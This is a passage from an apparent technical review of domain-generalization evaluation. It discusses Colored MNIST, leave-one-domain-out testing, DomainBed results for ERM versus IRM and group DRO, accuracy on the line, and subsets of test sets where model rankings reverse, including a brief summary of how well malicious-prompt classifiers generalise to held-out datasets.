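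The inequality holds for true risks, but a researcher has only a sample from each test domain. If 20 hospitals each provide 100 patients and the true risk is 0.2 at all of them, the highest measured risk will be about 0.28 on average. With many test domains and a small sample from each, the measured maximum can easily exceed the true supremum.

### Colored MNIST as a test

Colored MNIST shows how much a classifier's score can depend on the choice of test domain. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training domains, but in only 10% of those in the test domain. Label noise limits a perfect shape classifier to 75% accuracy in every domain. On the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time, and it is right more often than shape when the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier on those data ignores shape.

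The table gives the accuracy of four simple classifiers at different rates of agreement between colour and label.

| Classifier | 100% | 85% | 75% | 10% | 0% | Lowest at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 85% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, reversed | 0% | 15% | 25% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

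In the standard test domain, a classifier that uses shape scores 65 points higher than one that uses colour. The ranking flips at the point where colour predicts the label 75% of the time. If the designers had chosen a test domain where it did so 85% of the time, the colour classifier would have won by 10 points, and the benchmark would have favoured the reliance on colour that it was meant to expose.

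The standard test domain is not the worst possible one either, since a classifier that relies on colour scores 0% when colour never agrees with the label. The predictor that scores highest on the test domain also may not have the best worst case. A classifier that used colour in reverse would score 90% there and beat one that used shape, but it would score 0% in a domain where colour always agrees with the label. No learner would choose this classifier from the training data, but a researcher who selected models by their scores on the test domain might.

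Shape has the best possible worst-case accuracy over any set of domains with agreement rates on both sides of 50%. As in the cow example, a fixed classifier's accuracy is a linear function of the agreement rate, so a classifier that scored above 75% on both sides of 50% would also score above 75% at 50%. That is impossible, because colour is useless at 50% and no classifier can score above 75% there.

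Because of the same linearity, testing one model at 0% and at 100% agreement would give its exact worst case over all agreement rates. This works because the designers know how their domains differ. For hospitals, nobody has a formula for calculating the risk at every other hospital from the risks measured at two.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

On many benchmarks, researchers hold out each of the N domains in turn, much as in leave-one-domain-out validation, but report the results as test scores. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, describe the held-out domain as a proxy for the unseen target. Their main results give the average over held-out domains, as is customary, and include the worst domain's score only for benchmarks with very unequal class frequencies. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation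 across test domains as well as the average, and points out that the original DomainBed protocol reports only the average.

If the N domains are independent draws from a distribution Q, the leave-one-domain-out average estimates the average-case risk, not the worst-case risk, of a model trained on only N − 1 domains.

Using the highest held-out risk instead of the average would still not give the final predictor's worst-case risk, because each held-out risk comes from a different model. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) ran ERM on Colored MNIST, holding out each domain in turn. Accuracy was 71.8% and 72.8% on the held-out domains where color and label agree 90% and 80% of the time, and 10.0% on the one where they agree 10% of the time. The average, 51.5%, is not close to the accuracy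 in any of the three domains.

The pooled training data explain these scores. If the pooled agreement rate is between 25% and 75%, the most accurate classifier uses only shape. Above 75%, it uses only colour. Holding out the 90% domain leaves training domains with 80% and 10%, which pool to 45%, so ERM should learn shape. Holding out the 10% domain leaves a pooled rate of 85%, so ERM should learn colour.

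After testing, a company would train its final model on all three domains, where the pooled rate is 60%. With enough data, that model should use shape and score about 75% everywhere, even though the lowest leave-one-domain-out score is 10%. In the linear example, the held-out risks are instead too low. They are 1.95 and 0.50, but the ERM predictor trained on both gains has a risk of 277.4 at β = −200. The highest leave-one-domain-out risk is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the final model's worst-case risk.

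### Adding a fourth domain

Salaudeen and Koyejo also tried adding either of two domains to Colored MNIST. One has 70% agreement, similar to the two domains that already favour colour, and the other has 20% agreement, similar to the reversed one. They used oracle selection throughout so that poor hyperparameters would not obscure the effect. The pooled rates in the table follow from the design if the domains are equally large.

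| Benchmark | Held-out domain | Pooled agreement in training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% added | 90% | 53% | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| 70% added | 80% | 57% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| 70% added | 70% | 60% | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| 70% added | 10% | 80% | 16.3% | 36.4% |
| 20% added | 90% | 37% | 58.4% | 69.7% |
| 20% added | 80% | 40% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| 20% added | 20% | 60% | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| 20% added | 10% | 63% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

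With the 70% domain, ERM has a median accuracy of about 73% and a worst accuracy of 16.3%. With the 20% domain instead, its median falls to about 61%, but its worst rises to 52.6%. Group DRO's worst accuracy rises from 36.4% to 69.7%, while its median barely changes. Both benchmarks use the same algorithms and include the 10% domain, which is the hardest in the first benchmark. When that domain is held out, only the second benchmark still has a reversed domain in its training data.

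Only one row has a pooled rate above 75%, and ERM fails badly in that row. The pooled rates don't fully explain ERM's results, though, because they imply that it should reach about 75% in all four rows of the second benchmark, and it falls well short.

### The mean and the minimum

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, report both the mean and the minimum score across test domains. They trained each method on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. Each method's minimum therefore describes a single model, unlike in leave-one-domain-out testing, which trains a separate model for each held-out domain.

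All the methods scored above 90% on rotated and thickened digits, so the table shows only the two harder domains. MMD and CDANN match feature distributions, MLDG simulates domain shifts during training, and CaSN adds a causal criterion to IRM. The mean is taken over all four domain scores. For MLDG and the new method, it is half a point above the published figure.

| Method | Inverted | Thinned | Mean of four | Minimum |
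|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (best version) | 85.4% | 75.8% | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| CaSN | 39.3% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| IRM | 38.3% | 55.7% | 72.1% | 38.3% |
| Group DRO | 29.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 29.8% |
| CDANN | 26.8% | 66.3% | 70.3% | 26.8% |
| MMD | 34.2% | 52.4% | 69.2% | 34.2% |
| MLDG | 41.6% | 27.4% | 65.6% | 27.4% |
| ERM | 9.8% | 38.4% | 57.9% | 9.8% |

Ranking the methods by mean or by minimum gives the same top three and the same last place. In between, MMD ranks below group DRO and CDANN on the mean but above both on the minimum. Most methods also do much worse in the worst case than their mean suggests. IRM, for example, has a mean of 72.1% but misclassifies more than 60% of inverted digits.

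The minimum also has a weakness, because it can depend on a single test domain. If Cheng and Li had left out inverted digits, the minimum would be the score on thinned digits, CDANN would rise from seventh place to second, and MLDG would fall below ERM.

In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks where they could compute the true worst case and check which summary is closer to it. Their version of Colored MNIST has 101 domains, with colour settings from 0% to 100%. The learner gets between 4 and 24 of these domains, most with settings between 80% and 90% and the rest between 10% and 20%. For each of 14 algorithms, they trained a model on all the domains the learner was given, found its highest error across all 101 domains, and compared that error with the leave-one-domain-out results.

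Over 12 mixes of training domains, the average held-out error had a mean rank correlation of 0.37 with the true worst case, compared with 0.75 for the highest held-out error. In a mix of five domains between 80% and 90% and one at 10%, the correlation for the average was −0.46, so algorithms with lower average error tended to do worse in the worst case. Colour is more predictive than shape in five of the six held-out domains in that mix, which probably explains the negative correlation.

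Hwang and colleagues propose a third summary, which adds a penalty for uneven results:

highest held-out error + (highest − lowest) / (N − 2).

For a fixed predictor, this is an upper bound on the worst case if the highest and lowest observed errors each differ from the true extremes by at most 1/N of the full range. Suppose the available domains have agreement rates of 90%, 85% and 80%. The colour classifier's highest error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for shape, so the highest error alone favours colour. The new measure gives 0.30 for colour and 0.25 for shape, which correctly favours shape. But the colour classifier's true worst error is 1, so 0.30 is not a valid bound, and the right choice is partly luck. With rates of 90%, 88% and 86%, the measure would be 0.18 for colour and would wrongly favour it.

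The average did much better on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with 15 kinds of image corruption. When the learner had examples of all four styles, the average's mean correlation with the true worst case was 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the new measure. So the average may be a reasonable guide to the worst case when the available domains represent the whole family well, but usually nobody can check whether they do.

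### How much ordinary cross-validation misses

Leave-one-domain-out scores are far more informative than scores on data from familiar domains, though they do not measure the worst case. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two kinds of score for classifiers that separate malicious prompts to a language model from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so every test prompt comes from a dataset the classifier was trained on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a whole dataset at a time.

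Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For classifiers that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four language models, Fomin reports gaps between the two of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the dataset. This shortcut works in cross-validation and fails on a new dataset. It explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

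Accuracy on held-out datasets averaged 80.6% but ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. The results also depended on the language model. On one dataset, the classifier detected 98.9% of malicious prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

Fomin warns that the held-out score can be too optimistic if the datasets share a methodology, and that it does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the classifier. Such an attacker resembles the adversary in the worst-case objective, who sees the predictor before choosing the domain. The people who built the 18 datasets wrote or collected their prompts without seeing this classifier.

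### Held-out groups that are not really new

A held-out group can also be much easier to predict than its label suggests. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of which held out every material with some property, such as containing a given element or having a given crystal symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the test set's mean.

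Li and colleagues left one element at a time out of the training data, so the models had no examples of how that element bonds with others. A graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler tree-based model did so in 68%.

To explain this, Li and colleagues used each model's own representation of the materials to check how many test materials lay in regions well covered by the training data. The training data covered 76% of the test materials when magnesium was left out, but only 13% when oxygen was left out. In the oxygen test, R² on the uncovered materials was close to 0. Another test trained the models on materials with up to four elements and had them predict those with five or more. The training data covered 92% of these test materials, and the error was even lower than on ordinary held-out data, although earlier work had presented success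 on this task as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues conclude that most of these tests measure interpolation.

Model rankings and the effect of more training data were different on the few hard tests. Random forests, among the weakest models on ordinary held-out data, came first or second when the missing element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. Rankings changed in a similar way in Kostin and colleagues' gene-expression experiment when the shifts were in unseen directions. More data helped on the easy tests, but increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures without hydrogen made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large. A researcher who looked only at the average of all the tests could easily conclude that larger training sets improve generalisation to new chemistry.

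The coverage check is limited because it compresses each representation to two dimensions and relies on a chosen density threshold, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that density does not track error perfectly. It is also more reassuring in materials science than elsewhere, because the same physical laws determine the formation energy of every compound. In the linear example, every input can occur at every gain, but the best guess of the label changes with the gain. If the test domain were β = −10, half of its patients would have X2 readings between about −10 and 10, well within the range of the training data, but the ERM predictor's risk there would be about 4.2, fifteen times its risk at β = 10.

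## Does the strong record of ERM show that the substitutes fail?

Most of the evidence against surrogate objectives comes from average scores on held-out domains. In the best-known comparison, ERM did about as well as the methods meant to replace it. Some researchers conclude that ERM is close to the best possible method, while others argue that these test domains could not have exposed its weaknesses. They disagree largely about which test domains should be used to judge a method.

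### The DomainBed comparison

In 2020, new methods were hard to compare because papers used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run the methods under the same conditions. The version they published in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and seven image datasets, and each domain of a dataset serves as the test domain in turn. For each algorithm and test domain, they trained models with 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them with each of the three selection rules described earlier. They ran the study three times with new random choices and trained 58,000 models in all.

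The table shows average accuracy for ERM and five competing methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. The first three columns use training-domain validation, and the figures for the six datasets other than DomainNet are derived from the published scores.

| Algorithm | All seven datasets | DomainNet | Other six | Colored MNIST, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
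| CORAL | 67.5% | 41.5% | 71.8% | 58.6% |
| ERM | 66.6% | 40.9% | 70.9% | 57.8% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 33.6% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 33.9% | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% | 61.1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 63.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

No algorithm's average improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also write that none beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their own results with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%.

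Using a larger network improved accuracy more than changing the training objective did. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by about 3.7 points, more than the gap between ERM and any other algorithm in the comparison. With the larger network, ERM averaged 81.9% on four datasets for which other researchers had published results, compared with an average of 81.6% for the best published result on each dataset.

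The low averages of V-REx, IRM, group DRO and maximum mean discrepancy come mostly from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, all four are within a point of ERM. The results are close partly because most of the algorithms behave like ERM at some hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. Training-domain validation favours settings close to ERM because it measures the accuracy a penalty loses in the training domains but not the accuracy it gains in other domains.

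In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affects how images map to labels. With oracle selection, IRM beat ERM on it by about 10 points on average over the three held-out domains. If both methods scored about 72% on the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label, IRM would have scored about 59% on the reversed domain and ERM about 29%. This suggests that IRM's objective can help when the relation between colour and label reverses, and that the difficulty is choosing its settings without seeing the reversal.

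Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are cautious about their result. They say that nobody can prove a broad claim that an algorithm does not outperform ERM, because such a claim depends on the experimental setting. They also doubt that these are the right datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect labelled cartoons. They suggest using medical images from different hospitals or self-driving cars in different cities instead.

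### A benchmark from 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets and trained 7,402 networks, using training-domain validation throughout. They conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is best everywhere. For example, MBCD had the highest average on kitchen videos with sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ERM) but the lowest on motor faults (69.1%, against 69.9% for ERM).

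The next table shows average accuracy on held-out domains for ERM and two competing methods. MOOSA adds extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. JAT trains features that do not reveal the domain, which makes it the closest of the nine to the feature-matching surrogates.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | JAT | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
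| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

"Marginal" seems too pessimistic for some of these gains. With several training domains, MOOSA and JAT both have higher averages than ERM for every dataset and every combination of inputs, MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3 points and JAT by 0.5 to 4.1. But none of the nine methods is IRM, V-REx or group DRO, so the study provides little evidence about those surrogates. Much room for improvement also remains on the hardest domains. On the hardest motor domain, ERM scored 42.3% and MOOSA 51.1%, while a model trained on that domain scored 99.8%.

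Scores on ordinary image benchmarks have risen sharply since methods began using models pretrained on web-scale data. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the question of whether the methods themselves have improved at all.

### The argument that ERM is nearly optimal

One explanation for ERM's record is that there is little room to improve on it. In the 2024 version of *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues try to prove this. As in the first version, a distribution Q generates the domains, and the target is the average risk R_Q over new ones. The excess risk of a learning algorithm is its average risk minus the lowest average risk of any predictor in the class F. The minimax excess risk is

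inf_A sup_Q { 𝔼[R_Q(A(S))] − min_{f ∈ F} R_Q(f) },

where A is an algorithm and S is a training set with m examples from each of n domains. This is the excess risk of the best algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it.

Their first setting is covariate shift, in which every domain has the same P(Y|X). For typical classes of predictors, ERM's excess risk is then at most of order 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. To show that no algorithm can improve on this rate, they consider two extremes. If all the domains are identical, the training set is equivalent to mn ordinary examples, and even the best algorithm has an excess risk of order 1/√(mn) on the hardest such problem. If each domain consists of a single example repeated m times, the training set contains only n distinct examples, and the corresponding limit is of order 1/√n. The worst-case excess risk over both kinds of problem is at least the average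 of these two limits, which is of the same order as ERM's rate.

They then restrict the problem in two ways to see whether some other algorithm could do better:

- If the distance between any two domains is at most σ, ERM's excess risk is at most σ plus a term that shrinks with the total number of examples. With very few domains and many examples, the lower bound for any algorithm is about σ/4.
- If no input is more than ρ times as common in one domain as in another, the number of domains no longer matters. When the class contains the true labelling rule, enough data from a single domain lets ERM find the best predictor.

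Gouk and colleagues conclude that no method can substantially outperform ERM in any of the three settings. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) similarly explains the DomainBed results by proving that ERM is optimal up to a logarithmic factor under some conditions. Wang and colleagues instead blame the small number of training domains, which would limit every algorithm.

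The lower bounds are weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they concern rates. If complexity falls with the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for ERM under covariate shift is at least ten times the lower bound, so a method could have a fraction of ERM's excess risk without contradicting the theorems. The bounds also concern the hardest problem in each setting. In the two extreme problems used in the proof, knowing which domain each example came from doesn't help. An algorithm could do no better than ERM on those problems and still do much better on problems where the differences between domains are informative.

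More importantly for worst-case prediction, all three settings assume that P(Y|X) never changes. One predictor is then best in every domain, so with a rich enough class and enough data, doing well on average does not conflict with doing well in the hardest domain. The linear example and Colored MNIST violate this assumption, so the theorems do not cover the problem IRM was designed for, though they may well apply to the other six DomainBed datasets.

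### Accuracy on the line

Another argument in ERM's favour comes from comparing many models on the same pair of training and test domains. Taori and colleagues in 2020 and Miller and colleagues in 2021 found that models with higher accuracy on new data from the training domains usually have higher accuracy in the test domain as well. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Formally, for some number a and a small ε, every model f satisfies

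|Φ⁻¹(training-domain accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(test-domain accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. If a is positive, the two accuracies rise together.

Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that spurious features rarely matter in practice. A model that relies on a spurious feature should gain accuracy in the training domains and lose it elsewhere. If such models were common, the correlation should be weak or negative. The pattern would also explain why a larger network helped so much in DomainBed.

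However, the linear example can produce either pattern, depending on the test gain. The table includes a predictor halfway between X1 and the pooled ERM predictor.

| Predictor | Average training risk | β = 15 | β = 0 | β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway, 0.592X1 + 0.027X2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 75.5 |
| Pooled ERM, 0.185X1 + 0.054X2 | 0.185 | 0.037 | 1.67 | 277.4 |

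Lower training risk goes with lower test risk at β = 15, but with higher test risk at β = 0 and β = −200. The same three predictors appear in every column, and two of them rely on the instrument. A researcher who tested only at β = 15 would see no sign that this reliance is dangerous.

### The argument that the test domains were wrong

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the standard benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to a related 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the relation between the spurious features and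 the label reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

A short calculation on Colored MNIST shows what "sufficiently weak" means. Suppose a classifier goes by colour on a randomly chosen fraction q of the images and by shape on the rest. With the training accuracies given earlier (85% for colour and 75% for shape), it scores 75 + 10q percent on the pooled training data. If colour agrees with the label p percent of the time in the test domain, the classifier's accuracy there is

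75 + (p − 75)q percent.

Relying more on colour always raises training accuracy. It also raises test accuracy if p is above 75, which produces accuracy on the line, but lowers it if p is below 75. Between 50 and 75, colour matches the label more often than not, but less reliably than shape does. Below 50, the relation is reversed. Relying on colour can therefore lower test accuracy even if the test domain doesn't reverse the relation.

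Regression adds a case that this condition does not cover. In the linear example, the ERM predictor does worse than X1 at low and negative gains, and also at gains above about 29.6, where the instrument's signal is stronger than in training. At these high gains the predictor overshoots, which the squared loss penalises heavily.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so by their criterion these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious features. With the usual choice of test domain, they include PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, as well as two large benchmarks from a collection called WILDS, Camelyon (tumours in tissue slides) and CivilComments (toxic comments online). Colored MNIST passes when the researcher holds out the domain with 10% agreement. It fails when either of the other two is held out, because shape then predicts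 the label better than colour does in the pooled training data. DomainBed averages over all three choices, which dilutes the result from the only informative one.

For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relationships in real data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use and says that some critical situations need more robust models.

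This criticism shows that a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of robustness. Models that exploit the spurious feature do worse on a benchmark that meets the condition, so ERM was bound to struggle there. We can't infer from the benchmark's design how often a company will meet a domain with such a harmful shift.

### Reversals inside the standard test sets

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering the question in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, which examines subsets of the standard test sets. A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

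OODSelect starts with 710 to 4,200 models, depending on the dataset, all trained on the same domains. The models differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters. OODSelect records which test examples each model gets right, then looks for a subset of a given size on which test accuracy has the lowest correlation with training-domain accuracy. There are too many subsets to check, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum near the chosen size.

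The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
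| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, but on the selected 77% it was −0.60. Better models must therefore gain enough on the remaining 23% to outweigh their losses on the selected X-rays. For instance, if better models lose 2 points on the selected X-rays and gain 20 on the others, their overall accuracy rises by about 3 points.

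The examples in some of the selected subsets share features. At the Terra Incognita location, the selected pictures of bobcats tend to show a partly hidden animal or come from an infrared camera, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight. In the X-rays, one group of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) appears in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full test set. The share of X-rays labelled "no finding" is almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%. This rules out the simple explanation that better models predict "no finding" more or less often and that the subset collects the label they predict too rarely.

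### Does choosing the subset afterwards exaggerate the problem?

OODSelect chooses examples after seeing which ones the models get wrong, and with enough examples, some will show a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by choosing the subset with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another, where a chance pattern should mostly vanish. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not by itself produce the negative one. But both steps use the same images, so the check shows that the negative correlation extends to other models of the same kinds, not that it would appear in a similar share of new images.

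The sizes of the subsets are harder to interpret, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest models to 50% for the strongest, and every model gets another 9,000 images right. On all 10,000 images, accuracy falls only from 96% to 95%, but the correlation with training-domain accuracy is exactly the same as on the first 1,000, and applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies changes it only slightly. OODSelect can therefore enlarge a reversed subset with images on which all models do equally well, so the 77% figure for X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the X-rays.

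Mislabelled images can also produce a reversal without any spurious feature. A better model is more likely to recognise what the picture really shows, and the benchmark then counts its answer as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method does not confuse spurious features with difficulty or label noise, because the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. This control is only partly convincing, because those images also include ones that are too hard for any model, and on these the correlation would be near zero whatever happened on the mislabelled ones. Wrong labels are a real possibility in DomainBed's datasets. As noted earlier, most of the images that matched their captions least, according to a pretrained model, were mislabelled. Settling this would require checking the labels of the selected images by hand.

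Even if every reversal comes from a spurious feature, surrogates such as IRM and group DRO might do no better. The models in the study differ in architecture and settings but not in training objective, so the study doesn't compare ERM with IRM. The result is evidence that choosing the model with the best training-domain accuracy can hurt some groups of examples. Showing that IRM or group DRO would help those groups requires training models with these methods and testing them on the same subsets.

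### Which test domains each side assumes

ERM is well supported if new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, P(Y|X) is the same in all of them, and average risk is the right target. The objection to the benchmarks depends on E_ts including domains where a spurious relation is reversed or much weaker. In Colored MNIST, ERM's reliance on colour is unsuitable for a user who thinks the agreement rate could fall to 10%. A user who is sure that the rate will stay above 75% has no reason to give up an informative feature to guard against a reversal.

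The selected subsets help to judge how far-fetched a harmful domain would be. If a new hospital received only X-rays like those in the selected subset, each would be about 1.3 times as common there as in the full test set. A clinic that specialises in lung disease could easily differ from a general hospital by that much. The selected sketches in PACS would have to be about 16 times as common, and it is hard to think of a use where that would happen. The selected images in Terra Incognita include infrared ones, which a camera trap will keep recording at any new site.
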